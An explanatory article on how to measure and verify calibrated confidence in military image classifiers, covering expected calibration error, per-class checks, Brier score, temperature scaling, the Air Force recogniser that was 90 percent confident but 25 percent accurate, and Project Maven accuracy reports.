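# Verifying that military neural network classifiers report calibrated confidence

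## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A neural network classifier takes in an image, a radar return or some other measurement and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "truck", "missile launcher" or "bus". It also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the label is right. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 95% of the inputs it labels with 0.95 confidence. If its confidence exceeds the share of correct labels, it is overconfident. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to at least the early 1900s, when meteorologists suggested stating forecasts as probabilities and comparing them with the weather that followed.

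Calibration matters to a military buyer because people and machines act on a classifier's reported confidence. An operator may accept "launcher, 0.95" without checking but look again at "launcher, 0.60". Weapon logic compares the confidence with an engagement threshold, above which an object becomes a candidate for attack, so an inflated figure can make a harmless object a candidate. Fusion software, which combines the reports of several sensors, compounds the error. Suppose a radar and a camera, whose errors are independent, each report a launcher at 0.95, with even odds beforehand. The software combines the two into 0.997. If each sensor is right only 85 percent of the time when it reports 0.95, the correct figure is 0.97, and the risk of a mistake is about eleven times what the combined figure implies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025),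 written at the British defence firm QinetiQ, gives combining several systems as one reason to measure calibration, along with safety assurance and user trust.

### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a network with K possible labels produces K raw scores, which the field calls logits. They can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into numbers that have the form of probabilities:

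pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. The exponential makes every output positive, and the division makes the outputs add up to one. For example, if the scores are 4 for truck, 1 for launcher and 0 for bus, softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier then reports the label "truck" with a confidence of 0.936.

Researchers conventionally read a classifier's largest output as its probability of being right, and there is some theory to support this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which set off the current interest in the subject, defines confidence this way. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising log loss, a penalty described below, whose expected value is lowest only when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes. This does not guarantee that a network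 trained on a finite set of images will output those probabilities, so an output of 0.936 can't be assumed to mean a 93.6% chance of being right until someone checks the network's outputs against outcomes.

Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the label the classifier outputs, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. In words, among the cases with confidence p, the share of correct labels is p. The probability on the left ranges over a population of inputs with their true labels, so calibration belongs to a classifier on a particular stream of data and never to the classifier alone. It is also a property of groups. A single image labelled at 0.70 turns out right or wrong, and neither result shows the 0.70 to have been mistaken.

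Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time but always outputs 0.99 is overconfident, even though it is more accurate than a calibrated classifier that is right 60 percent of the time and always outputs 0.60. Calibration is also different from ranking ability, which is whether correct labels receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A classifier that gets half its labels wrong, but gives every correct label 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, ranks them perfectly. An analyst could use it to sort images for review, but its average confidence is nearly twice its accuracy.

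Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose, in another invented case, that 90 of every 100 vehicles on a road are trucks and 10 are launchers, and that a program labels every image "truck, 0.90" without examining it. The program only repeats the base rate, the share of all observed objects that belong to a class. It is right 90 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it will never find a launcher. Lane lists this problem first among seven disadvantages of the standard calibration measure. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) guards against it by requiring that a correction for calibration not raise the squared error of the predictions. A calibration figure needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a vendor could otherwise meet any calibration target by discarding information.

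### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Softmax confidences vary continuously, and two images rarely share exactly the same value. No finite test can therefore measure accuracy at a confidence of exactly 0.95. Testers group similar values instead and draw a reliability diagram:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that its developer did not train it on. Record the confidence for each image and whether the label was right.
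2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and sort the images into them by confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the share of correct labels.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, and draw the diagonal.

A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the fourth step, some plots place each point at the centre of its bin. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows that this can make a miscalibrated model look calibrated, or a calibrated one look miscalibrated. For example, if every image in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has a confidence of 0.99 and 95 percent of the labels are right, a point at the bin's centre falls on the diagonal and hides the overconfidence. The diagram also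 doesn't show how many images each point represents, so the counts belong next to it.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

For each bin m, the tester takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence and weights it by the bin's share of the n test images. Zero is the best possible value.

In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 images. It labels 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, and it labels the other 40 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 28 right. The last two rows of the table split those first 60 images by label.

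| Group | Images | Right | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels at 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| All labels at 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| "Truck" at 0.95 | 54 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "Launcher" at 0.95 | 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

ECE is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06, within the range of 4 to 10 percent that Guo and colleagues found typical of uncorrected networks. Yet when this classifier outputs "launcher, 0.95", it is wrong on five of six images. ECE does not reveal this gap of 0.78 between confidence and accuracy on the rare class. Six images give only a rough estimate of the error rate, however.

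ECE hides the launcher problem because it weights errors by number of images. At 0.95 confidence, 57 of the 60 labels should be correct, but only 51 are. The launcher labels account for 4.7 of the six missing correct labels and the truck labels for 1.3, but ECE spreads the shortfall over all 100 images. Calculating a separate gap for each label does not help if the tester then averages the gaps by number of images, because 54 gaps of 0.02 and six of 0.78 average 0.10, the same as for the undivided group. The tester has to report the launcher result separately. Giving the two labels equal weight would also expose the problem, with an average gap of 0.40.

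### Calibration label by label

Class-conditional calibration is calibration checked separately for each label the classifier can output. Among the images labelled "launcher" at confidence p, a share p should be launchers, and the same should hold for trucks and buses. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) argue for it in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* because a user always receives the label along with the confidence, so a guarantee that ignores the label is not the one the user needs. In their example, a patient hears that he has disease D with probability 0.6. Ordinary calibration means only that, of all patients given a 0.6 for any disease, 60 percent have the disease the model named for them.

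In their worked case, a model outputs two diagnoses equally often, both at 0.6, and is right 20 percent of the time on one and always on the other. The ECE is 0 because the opposite errors cancel, but the per-label error is 0.4. In the truck and launcher example, both labels were overconfident and the rare one had little weight. Gupta and Ramdas found milder cancelling in a real network, a ResNet-50 that sorted small photographs into ten classes. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean confidence of 0.545 matched the accuracy almost exactly, but the network was right about 20 percent of the time when it output one class and about 90 percent when it output another. Across the four network designs they tried, the per-label error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

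They call the stricter check "top-label calibration". Lane uses the same phrase for the ordinary check, which pools the labels, so "top-label ECE" in a vendor's report could refer to either.

A correction can greatly reduce the pooled calibration error while leaving most of the per-label error. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues applied a common correction to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, while the class-conditional version fell from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of the remaining error may be noise, since a thousand classes leave few images per class and estimates of calibration error tend to be higher on small samples. Small samples are a less likely explanation for the results of *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models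 that detect clinical conditions, because each condition has only two outcomes. The error was substantially higher for patients who had the condition than for those who did not, whether computed with 5, 15, 20 or 50 bins.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that ECE, like any average, cannot detect differences in calibration between subsets of the data. A military tester might define these subsets by label, or equally by sensor, range or season.

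A class-conditional check examines only the images that received the label in question, so a check on "launcher" misses a launcher that the classifier labels "truck" with probability 0.65, leaving 0.30 for "launcher". Class-wise calibration covers such cases by comparing the probability assigned to "launcher" on every image, whichever label the classifier chose, with how often a launcher was present. Even then, the sum of two classes' probabilities can be miscalibrated. Gopalan and colleagues show that a classifier can be calibrated for cats and for dogs and still be far off on "cat or dog". For a military user, the equivalent sum might be "launcher or air-defence radar".

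Full multi-class calibration removes these gaps by requiring the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Among images that receive exactly the list z, each class k must occur with frequency zₖ. Lane considers the lack of full calibration potentially important where the right action depends on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences, for instance a 5 percent chance that the "truck" is an ambulance. Checking full calibration takes a lot of data because the tester needs images for every possible list. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, and Gupta and Ramdas call the check infeasible from four or five classes on. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) proposes multidimensional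 reliability diagrams for this check, but only for up to four classes. A vendor who claims full calibration over twenty vehicle types should have to explain how it was measured.

### Bins, the tail and the worst case

The choice of bins can change ECE even when the classifier stays the same. In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 97 of 100 images correctly at a confidence of 0.92, and 93 of another 100 correctly at a confidence of 0.98. With ten equal bins, all 200 images fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.05. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies this cancellation of opposite errors as one of two faults in any binned estimate. The other is sampling error. Using more bins reduces cancellation but increases sampling error,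 because each bin contains fewer images.

Confident networks make the dilemma worse because their outputs cluster together. In Gupta and Ramdas's ResNet-50 test, nearly 92 percent of the images fell into the top one of ten bins, leaving about 8 percent for the other nine. One remedy is to set the edges so that each bin holds the same number of images. Nixon and colleagues found that with such bins, the rankings of correction methods changed less as the number of bins varied. But Lane notes that some of these bins become wide, which hides variation within them.

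The evidence is mixed on how much the number of bins matters in practice. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and found only small changes for most methods and a stable ranking. Segmentation labels every pixel of an image, though, so the tester has a very large number of cases to spread over the bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 rated its own certainty on exam questions and mostly answered 90, 95 or 100. Its ECE differed by up to about 13 percent between ten bins and twenty. Those are ratings in words and numbers rather than softmax values, but a vehicle classifier's outputs are just as crowded when nearly all of them are above 0.9, and its test set is usually small as well.

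Lane cites an experiment in which the best number of bins for 5,000 cases was 14, within the customary range of 10 to 20. Lee and colleagues object to using 15 bins for every model and dataset, because the right number depends on how irregularly accuracy varies with confidence. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. A tester can still fix the bins before seeing the results and report results for more than one setting.

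Pooling across confidence levels matters most at the top of the scale, where an engagement threshold is likely to be. Tail calibration is calibration among the most confident outputs, for example those above 0.95. In the invented test with 200 images, 100 outputs are in this range, all at 0.98. That confidence implies two errors, but the classifier made seven. ECE gives little weight to such differences because it measures them in absolute terms. If confidence is 0.999 and accuracy is 0.99, the gap is only 0.009, but the classifier makes ten times as many mistakes as the user expects.

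Several measures can assess high-confidence outputs separately. Lane describes ECE@k, which uses only the k most confident outputs, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a local index for any chosen range of confidence. Neither measures calibration for the outputs it excludes, and both combine results across labels unless the tester separates them. In the truck and launcher example, a cut-off of 0.90 would have selected exactly the 60 images in question, giving a measured gap of 0.10.

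Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, rather than the average gap. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, and Lane agrees that it may suit safety-critical systems best. It is unreliable on small tests because a bin with three images and one mistake can determine the result, and a slight shift in the bin edges can change it. In the truck and launcher example, it is 0.10 when the labels are pooled and 0.78 when they are separated.

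### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The full version covers the probabilities of all the labels. Applied only to whether the chosen label was right, it comes to 0.1665 in the truck and launcher example. Because so many of those images share the same confidence, the score splits neatly into the three parts that Lane describes:

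0.1665 = 0.0060 − 0.0054 + 0.1659

The first part is the calibration error, here in squared form. The second, called resolution, lowers the score when the classifier's stated confidence separates easier images from harder ones. The third is the score the classifier would have got by stating its overall accuracy of 0.79 every time, and it depends on how hard the images are. Calibration therefore makes up 0.006 of a score of 0.167, and a vendor could lower the total by improving accuracy even if calibration got worse. Scores from different test sets also can't be compared directly, because some sets are harder than others. The program that attaches "truck, 0.90" to everything scores 0.09 on its road full of trucks, which is a better score even though the program can't tell trucks from launchers. On the same images, a calibrated classifier that can tell them apart would score better still, but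 ECE doesn't measure that advantage.

Log loss, also called negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. An image's loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95, 3.0 when p is 0.05, 6.9 when p is 0.001, and infinite when p is zero. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When it is computed on whether the chosen label was right, the nine mistakes at 0.95 in the truck and launcher example produce half of the total loss from 100 images. The heavy penalty also means that one image an analyst mislabelled can dominate the result. Like the Brier score, log loss mixes accuracy with calibration.

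The measures can give sharply different results for the same system. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested a correction method on a small sample of radar images of military vehicles. Changing one setting reduced ECE from 0.300 to 0.062 and maximum calibration error from 0.473 to 0.179. Log loss fell only from 2.98 to 2.79, so a buyer who saw the ECE alone would have thought the problem mostly solved.

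### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized, is the usual first repair for a miscalibrated classifier. The developer freezes the trained network and runs it on a fresh set of labelled images, the calibration set. A short search then finds the temperature T, the single number that gives the lowest log loss on that set when every raw score is divided by T before softmax. From then on, the system divides all its scores by T. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences and one below 1 raises them. In the invented case with scores of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the scores to 2, 0.5 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100.

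The label is still "truck", because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also show that the method works without the raw scores, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same answer. A buyer who receives the full list of probabilities but has no access to the network can therefore fit a temperature independently of the vendor.

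Temperature scaling fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the "best" temperature pushes every confidence to 1. Mattei and Loureiro think the more realistic cause is a calibration set that is too small, and suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the correction can never add confidence. The method also assumes that the calibration images resemble those the system will classify in use.

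A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between labels or between levels of confidence. If the truck and launcher example had only those two labels, a temperature of 1.7 would lower the 0.95 group's confidence to 0.85, its true accuracy. But it would also lower the 0.70 group's confidence to 0.62, even though that group's confidence already matched its accuracy. The launcher labels would have a confidence of 0.85 and still be right one time in six. Gupta and Ramdas obtained lower per-label error in most of their tests by fitting a separate correction for each label. This method requires labelled images for every label, and the example has only six for fitting the launcher correction.

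## The Air Force target recogniser that was 90 percent confident and 25 percent right

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. He gave a rare public account of both the accuracy and the confidence of a military recogniser. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air Force Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest of 13 December.

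The program performed well at first, using data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down and searched for several missiles. On the new data, Simpson said, it was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried by its confidence, saying, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure.

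Neither Simpson nor Defense One said how many images the trial used, what kind of model the recogniser was, who built it or how it computed its confidence. Neither gave an accuracy figure for the original data. It isn't publicly known whether the Air Force wrote a test report.

The 90 percent figure can be read in three ways. Most naturally, it means an average confidence of about 0.9. The ECE on the new data was then at least 0.65, whatever bins a tester chose, because ECE is never less than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. That is far above the range Guo and colleagues found typical. Simpson may instead have meant that the program was highly confident about 90 percent of its labels. If "highly confident" means 0.9 or more, the average was at least 0.81 and the gap at least 0.56. The phrase "90% success rate" in Defense One's headline suggests a third reading,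 that 90 percent was an expected accuracy and not an output of the network.

The 25 percent figure is also ambiguous. When an image contains several missiles, "accurate" could refer to the share of missiles the program found or to the share of its detections that were right. Only the second can be compared with the program's confidence, because the program assigns no label or confidence to a missile it overlooks.

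Later accounts have altered the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* says the target was a surface-to-air missile, perhaps because Defense One mentions such missiles elsewhere as objects that are hard to photograph. Livingstone's (2026) Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, which Air Force Times also carried, attributes the 25 percent to "real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test. The 90 percent was also not a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values calculated from a sample.

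### Training data and confidence

Simpson blamed the result on "the wrong training data" and said it was no reason to stop pursuing AI for target detection. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who says such systems are brittle when their training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures. Military developers may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers therefore increasingly generate synthetic training images from real ones.

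Adding near-vertical images to the training data would probably have raised the program's accuracy at that angle. But the missing images explain its 25 percent accuracy better than its 90 percent confidence, because the softmax calculation doesn't necessarily lower confidence when an image is unlike anything in the training set. Even with the added images, the program could still have given wrong labels with high confidence to images from another unfamiliar sensor.

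Temperature scaling might not have lowered the confidence enough, even if the developer had fitted the temperature to near-vertical images. The largest of K softmax outputs is never below 1/K, so a recogniser with two labels can't output a confidence below 0.5, and one with three can't go below 0.33. The program could have output 0.25 only if it had four or more labels. It would still have been wrong three times out of four, but a confidence of 0.25 would have kept its labels below any sensible engagement threshold.

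### What ten images would have shown

A very small test would have exposed this failure. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tester runs the program on ten labelled images from the new sensor and angle, and that it gives each label a confidence of 0.9. If the confidence is justified, the probability of exactly k correct labels is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of ten. The chance of five or fewer correct labels is the sum of P(0) to P(5), which is 0.0016, or 0.16 percent. The table compares this with what happens when the true accuracy is lower.

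| Correct labels out of 10 | If accuracy is 0.90 | If accuracy is 0.80 | If accuracy is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.16% | 3.3% | 98% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.0009% | 0.09% | 78% |

A tester might decide beforehand to reject the program if it labels five or fewer out of ten images correctly. This rule would wrongly reject a program whose 90 percent confidence is justified about once in 600 tests. It would reject a program with Simpson's 25 percent accuracy 98 times in 100, since such a program would most likely get two or three labels right. But it would almost always accept a program with 80 percent accuracy, and detecting an error that small takes far more images.

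If the ten confidences vary but average 0.9, the chance of five or fewer correct labels is still at most 0.16 percent. For example, if five labels have a confidence of 0.8 and five have a confidence of 1.0, five or fewer can be correct only if all five of the less confident labels are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent.

The images need to be independent, however. A program may get ten frames from a single pass over the same launcher all right or all wrong. In the extreme case the frames amount to one image, and a program whose 0.9 confidence is justified would get all ten wrong 10 percent of the time. Several missiles in one image raise the same problem. The tester should use ten separate scenes, preferably from different places and days.

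Ten scenes are few compared with what training requires. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, says that training a single algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. A shortage of missile pictures can therefore make a good recogniser hard to build while still leaving enough pictures to show that a recogniser is this bad.

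The tester also has to report the new condition separately. Suppose a vendor's test set contains 990 oblique images and ten near-vertical ones. The program labels every image with 0.9 confidence and gets 891 of the oblique images and two of the near-vertical ones right. Overall accuracy is 0.893 and the ECE is 0.007, so the vendor could truthfully report excellent calibration on 1,000 images, even though the program failed on the near-vertical ones.

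The most important step was to test the new condition at all. The Air Force discovered the problem because it fed the program data from the second sensor. A larger test on the original data would not have revealed it, since 10,000 more oblique images provide no evidence about a near-vertical view.

Testing every plausible condition takes more work than testing one. With three sensors, three viewing angles, four types of terrain and either single or multiple targets, there are 72 combinations, which would require 720 images at ten each. Even a program that was right 90 percent of the time in every combination would have about an 11 percent chance of failing the five-or-fewer rule in at least one, so the tester should repeat any failed test on fresh images before rejecting the program. Some combinations may also be impossible to photograph in peacetime, and the list covers only differences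 that somebody thought of in advance.

### Accuracy figures for Project Maven

No comparable pair of accuracy and confidence figures is public for Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and initially used to find objects in drone video with AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes Maven's recognition models from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. Accuracy figures for "Maven" make sense only for the recognition models, because the platform as a whole has no single classification accuracy.

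Livingstone reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. She attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they were about two years old when her article appeared in March 2026. She doesn't specify the objects, the sensors or the number of images behind them.

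Other published figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent on people, vehicles and types of building one week after the first combat trials began. But Kraus (2026) says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, in another review of Manson's book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The two accounts may concern different places, or they may use different measures, since a program can find most of the vehicles in a video and still produce many false alarms.

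*Point, click, destroy* describes the closest parallel to Simpson's trial. The models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review doesn't report what happened to the models' confidence. If it had stayed at 0.7, a test of twenty images would probably have revealed the problem. A model would label nine or fewer of the twenty correctly 1.7 percent of the time if its accuracy were 0.7, but 95 percent of the time if its accuracy were 0.3.

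No newer figure for Maven's overall recognition accuracy appears to be public. CSIS says the Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure, and its evidence from those exercises concerns how few people a targeting cell needed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

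These numbers all measure accuracy, not calibration. A recogniser whose accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent in bad weather would still be calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount. Two recognisers that are each right 60 percent of the time would both fit the published Maven figures, but they could differ in how useful they are to an operator. One might be calibrated and give half its labels a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.25, so the operator could concentrate on checking the doubtful half. The other might give every label 0.90, which would overstate its accuracy and wouldn't help the operator decide what to check.

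It is also unclear how much confidence information Maven's users receive. CSIS describes yellow boxes around potential targets in live video and human analysts who validate the labels, but it doesn't mention a confidence value. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator working at that speed has little time to notice that a confident label is wrong.

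Public accounts of particular strikes don't fill the gap. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. US forces attacked it, killing two men and severely injuring a third. The survivor said they had been on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The account gives no confidence score for the detection, and even perfectly calibrated confidence in the label "vehicle" would not have shown who was inside.

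Reporting on the strike of 28 February 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, does not establish a link to classifier confidence either. According to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the causes were faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. Neither account mentions a miscalibrated image classifier. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and AI's exact role remained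 unresolved.

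## The 2017 experiment that found deep networks overconfident

The Air Force program failed on images unlike those it had handled well. But a classifier can also be overconfident on images from the same source as its training data. The best-known evidence is the 2017 experiment by Guo and colleagues at Cornell University. A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that newer networks were not well calibrated.

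The experiment compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. Both used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting corrections and 10,000 for testing. The ResNet mislabelled 27.83 percent of the test images and LeNet 44.92 percent. But the ResNet's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.53 percentage points, compared with 4.85 for LeNet.

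The experiment covered 19 combinations of network and dataset, and the table gives ten of them. The last column shows ECE after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Network | Wrong labels | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
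| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars (196 models) | ResNet, 50 layers | 14.28% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| House numbers (street photographs) | ResNet, 152 layers | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
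| Reuters (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The bird and car networks probably come closest to what a developer would build to recognise vehicles. Guo and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on a few thousand images, about 30 per species for the birds.

ECE was low on house numbers and Reuters articles partly because those networks made few mistakes. Confidence can't go above 1, so a network that is wrong 2 percent of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average. Even so, if the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was all overconfidence, its confidence implied that about 1.6 percent of its predictions were wrong, a quarter of the actual error rate.

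Temperature scaling lowered ECE in every case except Reuters. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own scaling factor, but the fitted factors were nearly identical, so the scores were mostly too large by one common factor. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 parameters fitted to 5,000 images, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent. ECE is an average, so a low value did not guarantee good calibration at every confidence level. On house numbers, one confidence bin was still 18 points off after temperature scaling, although such a figure can depend on very few images.

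The largest ECE in the experiment was 16.53 percent, about a quarter of the minimum ECE implied by the most natural reading of the Air Force figures. Overconfidence on familiar images would therefore probably explain only part of the Air Force failure.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then changed one property of the networks at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 raised its ECE substantially, even when the network made fewer mistakes. Widening a 14-layer ResNet by giving each layer more filters to detect patterns in the image had the same effect. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

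Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to make training run more smoothly. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer network, accuracy improved slightly but calibration got worse, whatever training settings they used. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore probably use too little. By 2015 the best ImageNet networks used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that any of these changes caused overconfidence.

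### Why confidence keeps rising

Their explanation rests on log loss, the penalty that training minimises:

1. Early in training, the network mislabels many training images. Correcting those labels lowers the loss, so accuracy and confidence rise together.
2. A large network eventually labels almost all its training images correctly.
3. The loss is still above zero, because the probability of each true label is still below 1. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same number greater than 1 brings those probabilities closer to 1 without changing any label, so the loss falls.
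4. Training therefore keeps increasing the scores. Confidence also rises on new images, including those the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network gives every image the scores from the earlier invented example (4 for truck, 1 for launcher and 0 for bus), so its confidence in "truck" is always 0.936. If training doubles the scores to 8, 2 and 0, confidence rises to 0.997, and the log loss on a training image of a truck falls from 0.066 to 0.003. Now suppose the network sees 100 new images, 90 of trucks and 10 of launchers. It is right 90 percent of the time before and after the doubling, but its average log loss rises from 0.37 to 0.60 because the loss on each mistake rises from 3.1 to 6.0. The training loss doesn't include these new images, so larger scores keep lowering it.

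Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the size of the training steps tenfold partway through, both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped at once. The log loss then rose again while the error rate fell further, from 29 to 27 percent, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse as its accuracy improved. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest mistakes would therefore choose an overconfident one. The temperature needed to correct the network also rose throughout training, as expected if the scores were growing too large.

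Overconfidence doesn't require a deep network, or one that fits its training data almost perfectly. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, which is equivalent to a two-class network with no hidden layers, is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. This holds even when the model has the right form and there are many more training examples than parameters, because a finite sample leaves the fitted weights slightly wrong. When the model gives a set of cases a probability of 0.9, their true probabilities vary and average less than 0.9.

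The gap is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data about halves it. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different output function that makes a model underconfident at some confidence levels, so the result doesn't hold for every classifier.

### Newer image models

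Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether newer image models were still overconfident in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). They compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others, were among the most accurate and best calibrated, as was MLP-Mixer. Neither design uses convolutions, the sliding filters in ResNets. BiT, a family of ResNets first trained on very large image collections, also did well.

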